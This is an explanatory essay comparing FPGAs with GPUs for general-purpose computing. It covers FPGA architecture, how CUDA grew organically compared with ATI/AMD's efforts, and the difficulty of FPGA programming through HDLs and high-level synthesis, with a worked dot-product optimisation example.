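# Whether FPGAs can match the growth of GPUs in general-purpose computing

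## What an FPGA is and how it differs from a GPU

A field-programmable gate array (FPGA) is a chip whose logic and wiring can be changed after it leaves the factory. The user loads a file that describes a circuit, and the chip behaves as that circuit until a different file is loaded. A graphics processing unit (GPU) has fixed circuits, and its user supplies a program, which is a list of instructions that the chip applies to many pieces of data at once. Either chip can take over heavy calculations from a computer's ordinary processor (the CPU). GPUs began as hardware for video games and became the main platform for parallel computing and artificial intelligence. FPGAs are still used mostly by specialists, such as makers of telecom equipment and engineers who test new chip designs.

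### The parts of an FPGA

The basic element is the lookup table (LUT), a tiny memory that does the work of logic gates. The inputs form an address, and the output is the bit stored at that address. Kastner, Matai and Neuendorffer (2018), in *Parallel Programming for FPGAs*, begin with a table of two inputs, which has four addresses and so four stored bits. The choice of bits decides which gate it becomes:

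| Input A | Input B | Bits for AND | Bits for OR | Bits for XOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Four bits allow 2^4 = 16 patterns, and there are exactly 16 logic functions of two inputs, so this one element covers them all.

Many current FPGAs use lookup tables with six inputs. Six inputs give 2^6 = 64 addresses, each storing one bit. Since each bit can be set to 0 or 1 independently, the table can implement any of 2^64 functions (about 18 billion billion). Suppose a machine should stop when at least four of its six sensors are on. Of the 64 possible sensor readings, 22 meet that rule, so the table stores a 1 at those 22 addresses and a 0 at the others. If the rule changes to "an odd number of sensors", 32 addresses need a 1, but the hardware and the lookup time stay the same. However, each extra input doubles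 the memory required. A single table with 32 inputs would need more than four billion bits, so design software splits large functions across many small tables.

Arithmetic works the same way. Two three-input tables compute one column of a binary addition, with one table giving the sum bit and the other the carry (DeHon, 1996, *Reconfigurable Architectures for General-Purpose Computing*). A 32-bit adder built this way takes 64 tables.

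Each lookup table has at least one flip-flop beside it, a cell that holds a single bit until the next tick of the chip's clock. Flip-flops let the circuit store values from earlier ticks. A signal has to get through all the logic between two flip-flops within one tick, so a designer can also use them to run the clock faster, by splitting a long chain of logic into short stages with flip-flops in between.

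The tables and flip-flops sit in a grid, with channels of wire running between them. Where channels meet, a switchbox joins or separates the wires using transistors, each controlled by a stored bit. The wires and switches take up most of the chip. In DeHon's 1996 review of the devices then on sale, they took up 80–90% of the area, memory for the settings took most of the rest, and the logic took a few percent. Those chips had far fewer built-in extras than today's, so the exact shares are dated.

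Those extras are the hard blocks, fixed circuits that manufacturers build in because lookup tables would do the same job less efficiently. The standard example is multiplication. DeHon (2000), in *The Density Advantage of Configurable Computing*, compared published designs for a 16-bit multiplier and found that area multiplied by time was about 130 times greater for one made from an FPGA's general logic than for a custom circuit. FPGAs therefore include multiply-and-add units, called DSP blocks, and small memories, called block RAMs. Each block RAM can serve only one or two requests per tick, but a large chip has thousands working at once. According to Kastner and colleagues, their combined bandwidth is in the terabytes per second.

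*Implementation of high-performance, sub-microsecond deep neural networks on FPGAs for trigger applications* (2019) lists about 1.2 million lookup tables, 2.4 million flip-flops, 6,840 DSP blocks and 2,160 block RAMs on one large chip, the Xilinx XCVU9P. The block RAMs are very fast but hold only a little under ten megabytes in total, so anything bigger has to go in separate memory chips.

A file called the bitstream configures all of this. It holds the contents of every lookup table, the position of every switch and the mode of every hard block. A large FPGA has more than a billion configuration bits, or more than 125 megabytes, according to Kastner and colleagues. Design software produces the bitstream from a description of the circuit, and this process can be very slow.

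An FPGA loads its bitstream once, and the bits then hold the circuit in place while data passes through. The bitstream is loosely comparable to a program, but the chip does not step through it. *The History, Status, and Future of FPGAs*, the write-up of a 2019 discussion among practitioners at Stanford University, defines an FPGA as "a chip that is programmed by a circuit" and adds that users can reprogram one every few hundred milliseconds. In that time, a 3 GHz processor completes roughly a billion clock cycles and can do a different operation on each. Some FPGAs reduce this difference slightly because they can load a new circuit into one region while the rest keeps running.

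### Computing in space and computing in time

A small task shows what difference this makes. Take a stream of numbers, such as temperature readings, and smooth it by combining each reading with the three before it:

output = a × (newest reading) + b × (second newest) + c × (third newest) + d × (fourth newest)

The letters a to d stand for fixed weights. If all four equal one quarter, each output is the average of the last four readings. Engineers call this calculation a four-tap filter. Each output requires four multiplications and three additions.

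A CPU does these one after another. DeHon's 2000 article lists 14 instructions per output. Seven do the multiplications and additions, and the other seven fetch the new reading, move the old ones along, keep track of addresses and store the result. Ordinary compiled code can need more instructions. Kastner and colleagues compiled a C version with a loop for a simple processor, the MicroBlaze, and estimated about 49 clock cycles per output, assuming one instruction per cycle.

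A GPU also fetches and executes instructions, but each instruction drives a whole row of arithmetic units, each working on its own data. The natural approach is to have each unit calculate a different output, so a row of 32 units produces 32 smoothed readings in one pass through the instructions. A GPU has many such rows, and keeping them busy requires many readings to be available at the same time. If readings arrive one at a time and each result is needed immediately, most of the units are idle.

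On an FPGA, the designer lays the formula out as a circuit of four multipliers, three adders, and a chain of registers (groups of flip-flops) that holds the latest readings. On every tick, a new reading enters, the older ones move one place along, and a finished output leaves, even though a given reading may take many ticks to travel through the circuit. The circuit doesn't need to fetch instructions, because each multiplier has only one job and is already wired to the right adder. *Programmatic Control of a Compiler for Generating High-performance Spatial Hardware* (2017) uses the usual terms, calling CPUs and GPUs "temporal" architectures, which spread a calculation over time, and FPGAs "spatial" ones, which spread it over the chip.

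The FPGA's advantage of 49 cycles to one is much smaller when measured in time. *FPGA Programming for the Masses* (Bacon, Rabbah and Shukla, 2013) puts the clock rate of FPGAs about ten times below that of CPUs and GPUs, which cuts the advantage to roughly fivefold. A modern CPU also completes several instructions per cycle, so a single filter on an FPGA might not be faster at all. The gain comes from running many filters in parallel, and by its count of DSP blocks alone, the XCVU9P has room for 1,710 of them. The designer can also use less hardware per filter. Kastner and colleagues describe a version with one multiplier and one adder that accepts a reading every four cycles and leaves the rest of the chip free for other work. A GPU programmer can't make this choice because the manufacturer has already fixed the number of multipliers and the circuitry around them.

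An FPGA lays a program out in space, so every operation occupies silicon even when it is idle. DeHon's 2000 article estimates that one bit's worth of FPGA logic, with its wiring and settings, took up as much area as 25 stored processor instructions. The FPGAs of the time still had around ten times the raw computing power of processors per unit of area, so they suited short calculations that run constantly. They did not suit the large amount of code that any real application has but seldom uses, such as menus, error handling and start-up routines. For this reason, a CPU commonly runs most of the program while an FPGA runs the busiest few percent. GPUs work alongside a CPU in much the same way.

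Even a short calculation can be a poor fit for a spatial layout. If each step needs the result of the one before, the next item cannot enter the circuit until the last one has left, and most of the hardware sits idle. For a loop of ten dependent eight-bit operations, DeHon calculated that an FPGA would use about ten times the area of the best-matched design. Dependent steps also slow a GPU. People compare the two chips because they suit overlapping kinds of work.

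### Where ASICs stand

An application-specific integrated circuit (ASIC) is a chip built for one job, and its circuits can't be changed after manufacture. Like an FPGA, it computes in space, but it has permanent wires where an FPGA has switches. This makes it smaller, faster and more power-efficient than an FPGA holding the same circuit. It is also the least flexible choice, because changing its function means designing and manufacturing the chip again, which Bacon and colleagues call "extremely expensive".

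DeHon's 1996 thesis classifies these chips by when their function is set. An ASIC's function is set before manufacture. A processor, such as a GPU, also has permanent circuits, but its instructions determine what they do on each clock cycle. An FPGA falls between the two because it is configured after manufacture and then keeps that configuration for seconds, months or the life of the product.

This middle position explains who has traditionally bought FPGAs. Chip companies such as Intel and AMD test a planned chip's design on FPGAs before paying to manufacture it. Telecom firms, whose technical standards keep changing, have shipped early versions of their equipment with FPGAs because an ASIC would have taken too long. In both cases the FPGA substitutes for a custom chip, which is different from replacing a CPU or GPU in general-purpose computing.

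### Two meanings of "general-purpose"

"General-purpose" has two meanings, and arguments about FPGAs often switch between them. In the technical sense, a general-purpose chip can compute anything, within the limits of its size. In the practical sense, many people rely on it for many different things. Thompson and Spanuth's *The Decline of Computers as a General Purpose Technology* attributes the success of ordinary computers to both. Theorists such as Turing and von Neumann showed how to make a universal machine. An economic cycle followed in which better products enlarged the market, which then funded further improvements.

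FPGAs pass the technical test easily. DeHon wrote in a 2000 article that they can perform "virtually any computational task" that fits on the device. For example, the MicroBlaze, the processor that needed 49 cycles for the filter, is a circuit that engineers load into FPGAs. An FPGA loaded with it can run any program the processor can, though slowly. GPUs seem weaker on this test, since Thompson and Spanuth describe them as able to do fewer things than universal processors, but to do those things better.

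The order is reversed in actual use. DeHon, Markovsky and colleagues (2006) wrote that computing on FPGAs "remains limited to niche applications" and to standing in for ASICs. Bacon and colleagues found in 2013 that software programmers had largely stayed away from FPGAs, and the Stanford group still referred to a "tiny community" in 2019. Kirk Saban, a vice president at AMD, which bought Xilinx in 2022, calls the FPGA "probably one of the least known types of semiconductors" in eeNews Europe's *AMD celebrates 40 years of Xilinx*. These are impressions rather than headcounts, and they have hardly changed over some twenty years. They come from people who know the field, most of whom build, sell or promote FPGAs and would have liked to report wider use.

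FPGAs are therefore general-purpose in the first sense but not in the second. The technology's age does not explain this. In 1960, Gerald Estrin of the University of California, Los Angeles, proposed a computer that would combine a fixed processor with rearrangeable circuits. Xilinx released the first commercial FPGA, the XC2064, in June 1985, about two decades before Nvidia released CUDA, its system for writing general-purpose programs for GPUs.

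At first, FPGAs were too small for most useful calculations. *Reverse-engineering the first FPGA chip, the XC2064* (2020) counts 64 logic blocks on that chip, whereas a processor of the same period could keep 512 instructions on the chip and reuse its one arithmetic unit for all of them. DeHon estimated that by the end of 1999 a single die could hold more than 50,000 lookup tables, enough for whole computations that had once needed a processor. The largest device described in AMD's *From Invention to AI Acceleration* has 18.5 million logic cells.

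## How GPUs gained their programmers, and what organic growth means

GPUs were also a poor tool for general computing at first. The name dates from 1999, when Nvidia used it for the GeForce 256, a gaming card that drew triangles and coloured them in. Programmers could adjust how such a chip drew but could not run their own programs on it, and *Close to the metal* (Rella, 2023) quotes a description of the early chips as "configurable but not programmable". Nvidia loosened this restriction in 2001 with the pixel shader, a short program that the chip runs once for every pixel to work out its colour.

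### Calculations disguised as graphics

A colour is a few numbers, so a program that calculates colours can do other calculations too. In the early 2000s researchers began to use GPUs this way. According to Rella, they had to rewrite their mathematics as shading operations and their tables of numbers as textures, the images that a game wraps around 3D objects.

The four-tap filter from the previous section shows how this worked. The programmer stored the temperature readings as pixels in a texture and told the GPU to draw a flat rectangle with one pixel for each output. For each pixel, the shader looked up four neighbouring readings, multiplied them by the weights a to d, and wrote the total as a colour, just as it would to blur an image. The programmer then copied the picture back and read its colours as numbers.

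Calculations that were less like image processing were harder to program. A shader could write only to its own pixel, so even sorting a list required a workaround. A chemist who wanted to simulate a protein on a GPU first had to learn a graphics programming interface.

In 2004 Ian Buck and colleagues at Stanford University released a version of the Brook language that let programmers use GPUs without writing graphics code. Brook extended C, which most scientific programmers already knew. The programmer wrote a function, called a kernel, and named the data to apply it to, and the Brook compiler produced the shaders and textures. The chip was still built for drawing, and its restrictions still applied. Buck later led the development of CUDA at Nvidia.

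### CUDA and the deep-learning frameworks

Nvidia changed the hardware as well as the language. Earlier chips used separate units to process the corners of triangles and the pixels. The 8800 GTX, a gaming card from November 2006, had a single pool of "unified" shaders that could do either job. Peddie (2026), in *8800 GTX laid AI computing foundation*, credits this design with making GPUs programmable. Nvidia announced CUDA the same month the card came out, and programmers could download it in 2007.

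In CUDA, the filter takes a few lines of C. The programmer writes the formula for one output and requests one copy for each output. Each copy has a number, so copy 5,000 calculates output 5,000. Copies can read and write anywhere in the card's memory, and nearby copies can share data. Buck told Computer Weekly that inventing a new language "would have been the academic thing". He instead asked whether he could "take C and change it as little as possible".

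OpenCL followed in 2008. It works similarly, but it is an open standard that any chip company can support, and Bacon and colleagues note that its programs can run on CPUs as well as GPUs.

The best-known CUDA program of the next few years came from Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton at the University of Toronto. In 2012 they entered a neural network, now called AlexNet, in the ImageNet competition, where programs had to identify what was in a photograph. They trained it for five to six days on two GTX 580 gaming cards. The correct label was missing from its top five guesses for about 15% of the images, against 26% for the runner-up. Training a neural network consists mostly of multiplying large tables of numbers. This suits a GPU, as drawing does, because the chip repeats one operation on a great deal of data. Nobody had designed gaming cards to train neural networks, and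 some researchers now call such luck the hardware lottery.

Krizhevsky had to write his own GPU code for the slowest parts of the network. Two years later Nvidia released cuDNN, a free library with fast versions of those parts. Deep-learning frameworks, which are toolkits for building neural networks, could then call cuDNN instead of using their own GPU code for those parts. Caffe was an early framework, and TensorFlow and PyTorch came later. PyTorch users write in Python and may never see CUDA code.

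### How many people use CUDA

Nvidia's latest figure is more than 11 million developers (Peddie, 2026, *CUDA turns 20, with 11 million developers*). All the counts come from Nvidia, which has changed what it counts. The table's earlier counts come from Nvidia slides from the time of its Tesla T10 chip, a blog post by an Nvidia manager (Ramey, *2 Million Registered Developers, Countless Breakthroughs*), an Nvidia fact sheet (2025) and Nvidia's *2026 Annual Review*.

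| Date | Developers | Whom Nvidia counted |
|---|---|---|
| About 2009 | 25,000 | "Active developers" |
| 2020 | 2 million | People registered with its developer programme |
| 2025 | 6 million | Members of the developer programme |
| Early 2026 | 7.5 million | Users of CUDA "and our other software tools" |
| November 2026 | 11 million | People who build on CUDA "across the computing stack" |

The developer count in the last row could include people who use PyTorch but have never written a kernel. The count also probably didn't grow as fast as the table suggests. Nvidia's March 2026 anniversary post, *20 Years of CUDA*, put the number of CUDA developers at 6 million, so either the number nearly doubled in eight months or Nvidia widened the definition. A brochure from the same year, *2026 Highlights*, reprints a Forbes figure of "over 4 million".

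Registration figures also leave out some users, because nobody has to register to use CUDA. Ramey reported that an average month brought 39,000 new registrations and 438,000 downloads of CUDA. Downloads overstate the number of users, since one person may download each new version on several machines.

Other measures show the same rise. HPCwire's *GTC15 Keynote Highlights 10x GPU Computing Growth* (2015) reports Nvidia's comparison of 2008 with 2015, and SlashGear's *NVIDIA's Jen-Hsung Huang Shows Explosive Growth Of CUDA At GTC 2012* (2012) gives two figures for the year of AlexNet:

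| | 2008 | 2012 | 2015 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CUDA downloads | 150,000 | 1.5 million | 3 million |
| Universities teaching CUDA | 60 | 560 | 800 |
| CUDA applications | 27 | – | 319 |
| Research papers | 4,000 | – | 60,000 |

CUDA downloads had already grown tenfold by May 2012, some months before AlexNet won the ImageNet competition, so deep learning did not create CUDA's user base. Scientists in fields such as molecular simulation had been building it for five years, and the Toronto group behind AlexNet could draw on it.

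### Four conditions of organic growth

Organic growth here means growth in users and software that comes from people adopting a platform on their own initiative and building on each other's work. It is different from growth through a few large contracts, where a customer hires specialists to solve one problem and the solution stays inside the company. Four conditions made it possible for GPUs:

1. People already owned the hardware, having bought it for another purpose.
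2. A first experiment cost little money and time.
3. Code still ran on the next chip, and ran faster.
4. Other people could reuse the results.

Gamers met the first condition. The Nvidia slides that gave the figure of 25,000 active developers also put the number of GPUs able to run CUDA at 100 million, or 4,000 for every developer. Hardly any of these chips had been sold for computing. Nvidia's Tesla line, which was meant for scientific work, shipped 6,000 units in 2008, according to HPCwire. The machines were in place before the programmers. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, joked that "Your parents paid for you to be NVIDIA customers" when he made the same point in his keynote of March 2026.

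A student whose gaming PC had a suitable card could try CUDA for free, in a language close to one the student probably knew. A student without a suitable card could buy the 8800 GTX for about $600, or a cheaper card that ran the same programs more slowly. Even if the experiment failed, the student could still use the card for games. A working program could move to a server without a rewrite, which a later set of Nvidia slides promoted with the slogan "Develop on GeForce, deploy on Tesla". FPGA boards of comparable power have generally cost far more, and few people have one at home.

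CUDA programs keep working from one chip to the next because of how CUDA divides up work. The programmer groups the copies of a kernel into blocks, and each block must be able to run without waiting for the others. The chip runs as many blocks at once as it has room for. A job of 1,600 blocks takes 100 rounds on a chip that fits 16 blocks at a time and 10 rounds on one that fits 160. The programmer does not have to change the program or know which chip the user has. Nvidia's compiler can also produce instructions for an imaginary, generic GPU, which the driver on each computer translates for the real one.

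Buck told Computer Weekly that CUDA 1.0 code for an early GeForce card can run "a million times faster" on Nvidia's latest design, Vera Rubin. A speed-up that large would require a program with an enormous number of blocks, since a small job cannot fill a large chip. Old code also makes no use of newer features, such as the tensor cores that Nvidia added in 2017 for neural networks, unless it calls a library that does. Even so, programmers could expect the same code to run faster on new hardware every couple of years, without having to rewrite it. FPGA tools have a weaker record of carrying old code forward to new chips.

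People reused GPU code in several ways. Klaus Schulten's group at the University of Illinois added GPU support to its programs for simulating and viewing molecules, which other laboratories already used. Peddie recounts that in 2013 researchers at three universities used such tools to help work out the structure of the shell around HIV's genetic material. Those researchers did not have to become GPU programmers. A company that calls one of Nvidia's libraries, which now number more than 1,000, does not have to learn GPU programming either. It benefits from Nvidia's tuning, including tuning done after the company wrote its own code. Huang also mentioned "a couple of hundred thousand public projects" that use CUDA.

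These conditions reinforce one another. Reusable code is of little use if it stops working on the next chip, and a cheap first experiment matters less if nobody can build on it.

### The feedback loop

Nvidia's annual review describes a "flywheel". Developers come to CUDA for what it can do and create new algorithms. Some of these algorithms lead to breakthroughs and then to new markets, where customers buy more GPUs. These sales enlarge the installed base, which attracts more developers. Huang calls the installed base the "single hardest thing to achieve".

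Hardware sales also pay for the software. CUDA and most of its libraries are free, so Nvidia recovers their cost by selling chips. Market size matters a great deal because a library costs the same to write however many people use it. If speeding up one routine takes $1 million of engineers' time, that comes to $10 per chip across 100,000 chips, but ten cents across 10 million. A company with a small market either charges more or tunes fewer routines, and both put off new users. Thompson and Spanuth described a similar cycle for ordinary processors.

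More than half of Nvidia's engineers work on software, and the company has spent $76.7 billion on research and development since its founding, according to its annual filing. Data centres accounted for $107.6 billion, or 93%, of its $115.8 billion revenue in the latest quarter, so the gamers who supplied the first installed base are now a small part of the business. Customers now buy GPUs specifically for AI, partly because the software already exists.

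The loop also makes CUDA harder to leave. A team that writes directly in CUDA faces a costly rewrite if it wants another company's chip, and Peddie warns buyers about this. Some of CUDA's recent growth must reflect that cost, but the developer counts don't show how many people prefer CUDA and how many are stuck with it. Huang's evidence for the loop is also ambiguous. He said that cloud prices for Ampere, a GPU design about six years old, were rising, and he credited software that keeps old chips useful, but a shortage of new chips would also raise those prices.

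### ATI and AMD: the same gamers, a different result

The four conditions come from Nvidia's success alone, so they might be coincidental. ATI provides a check because it was in nearly the same position as Nvidia. It was the other large maker of gaming GPUs, and millions of PCs had its Radeon cards. In October 2006, a month before Nvidia announced CUDA, the Folding@home project released a program that let volunteers simulate proteins on their ATI cards. AMD bought ATI the same month.

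ATI launched Close to Metal, its answer to CUDA, also in 2006. It let programmers bypass the graphics interface, but they had to write in something near the chip's own instructions, whereas CUDA let them write in C. AMD later dropped Close to Metal in favour of OpenCL, as Rella records. AMD's present system, ROCm, arrived in 2016, when CUDA was almost ten years old.

ATI and AMD clearly met the first condition. They met the second only in part, since the cards were cheap but learning to program them took a lot of time. They failed the third, because someone who wrote a program for Close to Metal in 2007 had to rewrite it within a few years, even though AMD was still selling Radeon cards. That also discouraged reuse, since few people will write or depend on a library for an interface that may disappear.

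CUDA became the usual choice for general-purpose GPU work. According to Rella, a list of the world's 500 fastest supercomputers included 146 with accelerators, and Nvidia supplied the accelerators in about 92% of them. Nvidia has kept its lead even as AMD has narrowed the gap in speed. In the MLPerf training benchmarks of June 2026, AMD's MI355X came within about 5–6% of Nvidia's B200 on two language-model tasks, but Peddie still considers Nvidia ahead in software and very large clusters.

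An installed base therefore gives a company only a chance to build a following. OpenCL's history also suggests this. Its programs could run on both AMD's and Nvidia's cards, so its potential installed base was larger than CUDA's from the start, but it still came second to CUDA. One likely reason is that no single company stood to gain from making OpenCL excellent. A chip maker that paid for a first-rate OpenCL library would also have helped its competitors' customers, and code tuned for one company's chip is often slow on another's.

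AMD may have understood what was needed but been unable to afford it, because it had just paid about $5.4 billion for ATI and lost more than $3 billion in each of the next two years. Nvidia also had Buck and his experience with Brook. With only two companies to compare, nobody can say how much of the difference came from the language, the continuity or the money. But the result is hard to explain by the hardware, which was similar, or by the number of cards in people's homes.

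### Did Nvidia buy its growth?

Nvidia's spending raises doubts about whether CUDA's growth was organic, because it can be seen as the result of a long and expensive marketing campaign that eventually paid off. Nvidia put CUDA on every GPU for years before many customers asked for it. Huang says that this "consumed the vast majority of our company's profits" when the company couldn't afford it. Buck told Computer Weekly that it "cost the company billions" and made no money for ten years. Nvidia also worked to create demand. Its chief scientist, David Kirk, taught one of the first university courses on CUDA and co-wrote a standard textbook. The company sends engineers to help software firms adapt their products, runs its own training institute, and, in the words of its annual report, will "evangelize AI" through partnerships with hundreds of universities.

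Both men have reason to tell the story as one of courage rewarded, and "no money for ten years" needs qualifying. Nvidia had shipped 450,000 Tesla GPUs by 2015, so it had income from computing well before the ten years were up, even if that didn't cover the cost. But the basic claim is believable, and the AMD case supports it. Without years of spending on software, Nvidia's gaming cards would probably have ended up like ATI's.

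Nvidia's spending does not explain why people wanted to compute on GPUs, however. Researchers were doing so before CUDA existed, when they had to represent their data as images and no manufacturer was paying for libraries, which is strong evidence that the demand was unprompted. Nvidia then spent most of its money on things that anyone could use for any purpose, such as the compiler, the libraries and the promise that old code would keep working. These allowed three people in Toronto to try the idea behind AlexNet on two gaming cards, without Nvidia needing to foresee or commission the work.

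The growth was organic among users, though Nvidia subsidised it heavily. Nvidia's help to particular software firms and universities makes this distinction somewhat less clear, and there is no way to know how many of them would have adopted GPUs without it. A definition of organic growth that ruled out all subsidy would be of little use, because it would probably exclude every successful computing platform. The comparison with FPGAs should therefore focus on whether people with no obligation to the manufacturer can start on their own and share what they make.

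Nvidia's subsidy of CUDA also depended on gamers, whose purchases funded it and put CUDA-capable chips in people's homes. FPGA makers had paying customers too, in telecoms and chip testing, and could have spent more on software. But those customers' FPGAs were inside network equipment and engineering labs, where curious students had no access to them.

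## Programming an FPGA: from source code to circuit

A student who got an FPGA then had to describe a circuit for it. CUDA is C with a few additions, but FPGA programmers traditionally write in a hardware description language (HDL), usually Verilog or VHDL. Both date from the 1980s and differ from ordinary programming languages in much more than vocabulary.

### Hardware description languages

Verilog looks familiar to anyone who knows C because it has variables, loops and if-else statements. In hpc.social's *Are FPGAs the answer to HPC's woes?*, a scientific programmer who tried the language calls the resemblance deceptive, because Verilog runs more or less all of its lines at once instead of one after another, as C does. The lines can run at once because each describes a piece of hardware that is always present.

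Swapping two values shows how Verilog differs from C. In C, the lines a = b and b = a leave both variables holding the old value of b, so the programmer needs a third variable. In Verilog, the corresponding lines can describe two registers that take their inputs from each other. On the next clock tick, both registers load simultaneously, which swaps the values.

The designer also has to plan what happens on every tick. Suppose a circuit multiplies each temperature reading by a weight and then adds the original reading to the product. If the multiplier takes three ticks, the designer has to delay the original reading by three ticks as well, by passing it through three registers. Without them, the adder combines each product with a reading that arrived three ticks later. The design software accepts either version because both are valid circuits. If the designer later splits the multiplier into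 more stages to run the clock faster, the product takes more ticks to arrive, and the designer has to adjust every path that depended on the old delay.

Only part of each language can become hardware. Verilog has commands for printing a message or waiting ten nanoseconds, which are useful in a simulation but don't correspond to any circuit. Bacon and colleagues described the usable part as narrow and said that each software vendor chose its own. In their example, converting Celsius to Fahrenheit took one line of arithmetic in C, but in an HDL the engineer had to generate a floating-point multiplier and adder with the FPGA maker's software and then connect them. Tools have improved since 2013, but an HDL still leaves far more of these decisions to the engineer than C does.

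Finding mistakes is also slow. A software programmer can add a line that prints a suspicious value, but a hardware engineer writes a second piece of code, called a test bench, that feeds inputs to a simulation of the circuit. The engineer then reads the waveforms, a chart with one row per signal showing how it changed over time. A wrong answer on tick 40,000 may come from a signal that went wrong thousands of ticks earlier, in a row the engineer has not checked. According to Bacon and colleagues, testing takes up more of a project than any other activity, and simulations run many orders of magnitude slower than the real chip. If a simulation runs a million times slower, simulating one second of the chip's operation takes more than eleven days.

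Simulation speed remains a problem. *Naviq* (2026), which presents a competing simulator, timed AMD's Vivado software on a 24-core server and judged its circuit-level simulation too slow for comparing many designs. Vivado also has a faster model, but it estimates performance less accurately.

### High-level synthesis

High-level synthesis (HLS) tools take over much of this work. The programmer writes C or C++, and the tool produces the Verilog or VHDL. It does so in four steps:

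1. **Parse.** The tool reads the code and works out which operations depend on which. It also trims the data, so a loop counter that never exceeds 1,024 gets 11 bits and not the usual 32. Some ordinary C is off limits, such as functions that call themselves and requests for more memory while the program runs.
2. **Schedule.** The tool assigns each operation to a clock tick. With a slow clock, a multiplication and an addition may fit into one tick. With a fast clock, the multiplication alone may need several.
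3. **Bind.** The tool assigns each operation to a piece of hardware, such as a multiplication to a DSP block or an array to a block RAM. Two multiplications that happen on different ticks can share one multiplier.
4. **Emit.** The tool writes out the circuit in an HDL, along with a controller that starts each operation on the right tick.

The tool therefore handles the delays that an HDL designer has to track by hand. But plain C cannot express how much hardware to use or which operations should overlap, so programmers supply this information through pragmas, which are annotations in the source code.

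### Worked example: a dot product

A dot product multiplies two lists of numbers element by element and adds up the results. Neural networks consist largely of this operation. In C, for two lists of 1,024 whole numbers:

```c
int sum = 0;
for (int i = 0; i < 1024; i++)
    sum += a[i] * b[i];
```

Assume each list is in its own block RAM, and a read takes one tick, a multiplication takes two ticks and an addition takes one tick. If the tool follows the code as written, it finishes each pass through the loop before starting the next. That takes 4 × 1,024 = 4,096 ticks, and the multiplier is idle half the time.

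With the pragma PIPELINE, the tool builds a circuit that starts a new pass on every tick, before the earlier ones have finished. The first pass takes four ticks and another finishes on each tick after it, so the loop takes 1,027 ticks in total. Recent versions of AMD's tool do this for simple loops even without the pragma.

Pipelining works here because adding whole numbers takes only one tick, so each new sum is ready when the next pass needs it. Adding floating-point numbers often takes longer. If it takes four ticks, each addition has to wait four ticks for the one before, and the loop again takes about 4,096 ticks, even with the pragma. The usual fix is to keep several running totals, add to each in turn, and combine them at the end. *An MLIR pipeline for offloading Fortran to FPGAs via OpenMP* (Rodriguez-Canal, Katz and Brown, 2025) describes a Fortran compiler that can make this change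 when the programmer marks the sum. Someone writing HLS code by hand has to know to make the change themselves.

The circuit needs more multipliers to do more than one multiplication per tick. UNROLL with a factor of eight makes eight copies of the loop body, which should cut the number of passes from 1,024 to 128. However, the circuit now needs eight elements from each list on every tick, and a block RAM has at most two ports for moving data in and out, so each group of eight takes four ticks to read. The loop takes about 520 ticks, roughly half as many as before, although the programmer asked for eight times the hardware.

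The remedy is ARRAY_PARTITION, which spreads a list over several block RAMs. Four block RAMs with two ports each can supply eight elements per tick, but only if the programmer divides the list suitably. If the first 256 elements go into the first block RAM, the next 256 into the second and so on, eight neighbouring elements nearly always sit in the same block RAM, which can supply only two of them per tick. Assigning consecutive elements to the four block RAMs in rotation puts two of any eight neighbours in each. The loop then takes about 134 ticks.

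| Version | Multiplications per tick | Total ticks |
|---|---|---|
| Plain C | 0.25 | 4,096 |
| Pipelined | 1 | 1,027 |
| Pipelined, unrolled by 8 | 2 | about 520 |
| Pipelined, unrolled by 8, lists divided over 4 block RAMs | 8 | about 134 |

The last version is about 30 times faster than the first, and only the pragmas differ. Choosing them correctly requires knowing how many ports a block RAM has, which the code doesn't show. A wrong guess can make the circuit slower. *Agent Factories for High Level Synthesis* (Bhandwaldar, Choudhury and colleagues, 2026) reports that fully unrolling a short loop in a program for comparing genetic sequences raised its running time from 26 ticks to 71, because the copies of the loop body competed for memory ports.

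### What real programs need

Larger programs also have to move data on and off the chip. *Democratizing Domain-Specific Computing* reports that when plain C code for one layer of a neural network was put through Xilinx's HLS tool, the resulting circuit was 108 times slower than a single CPU core. Port conflicts were one of five causes. The circuit also fetched 32 bits at a time over a connection that could carry 512, went back to external memory for data it had already used, sat idle while it waited for data, and ran its loops one step at a time. A CPU's built-in circuits handle most of these problems automatically, so a C programmer may never have had to think about them.

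Fixing all five made the circuit 9,676 times faster than the first attempt and about 89 times faster than the CPU core. The final code had 28 pragmas and 150 lines. FPGAs can be worth the effort, but the first attempt was more than 100 times slower than the CPU core, and a programmer who stopped there would have seen no reason to use one.

More than 40% of the lines in a real genomics program existed only to suit the hardware, according to a 2022 finding by Cong and colleagues, cited by Bhandwaldar and colleagues. *LAAFD* (2026) describes a grid calculation, in which each point depends on its neighbours, that takes about ten lines of C++ but can grow to hundreds in a well-tuned HLS version. Much of the added code restructures the program so that data flows through the chip in the right order, which no pragma does.

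### Did HLS open FPGAs to software programmers?

HLS has made it much easier to get a working circuit. Rodriguez-Canal and colleagues call AMD's Vitis software "a major success" because a single command can run HLS and all the later steps that produce a bitstream. *Otus Supercomputer* (2025), which describes a university machine with FPGA cards, reports that the centre focuses its support on HLS because C++ makes the cards easier for users to program.

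Rodriguez-Canal and colleagues built a compiler to make FPGAs easier still to program. Many scientific programs are in Fortran, and the people who write them already know OpenMP, a standard set of annotations for running loops in parallel on CPUs and GPUs. A programmer marks a Fortran loop with an OpenMP annotation, and the compiler produces the FPGA circuit and the code that moves data to and from the card. On two standard linear-algebra routines, the running times were within 1% of those for hand-written HLS code.

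The programmer therefore loses nothing by using Fortran, but the hand-written versions were slow too. In the simpler routine, which scales one list and adds it to another, both versions took about 1.07 seconds to process ten million elements, while one core of a modern CPU needs a few hundredths of a second at most. Rodriguez-Canal and colleagues acknowledge that the tools guarantee only a correct result, and that good performance still requires major changes to the algorithm.

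Critics of HLS focus on this gap. *What Happened with FPGA Acceleration?* (2022), by an engineer who had moved from FPGA design to software, argues that the tools became at best "productivity tools for hardware engineers". The author found nearly as many lines of pragmas as lines of code in typical HLS programs, and switched from Xilinx's tool to SystemVerilog, a newer version of Verilog, for a project of their own. *Democratizing Domain-Specific Computing* also reports that hardware designers increasingly use HLS but software programmers still struggle with it. *Stepping Stones Towards Domain Acceleration Using AI-Driven High-Level Synthesis Design* (Abi-Karam, Zhou and Hao, 2026) concludes that HLS "has not yet democratized hardware design in practice".

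The last two groups develop software to make HLS easier, so they have some reason to stress how hard it is, but teaching materials suggest that they are not exaggerating. The slides for the twelfth lecture of *FPGA module training* (Sharma, 2026), a course for physicists, list nine kinds of pragma that the class had already covered and ten more for that day.

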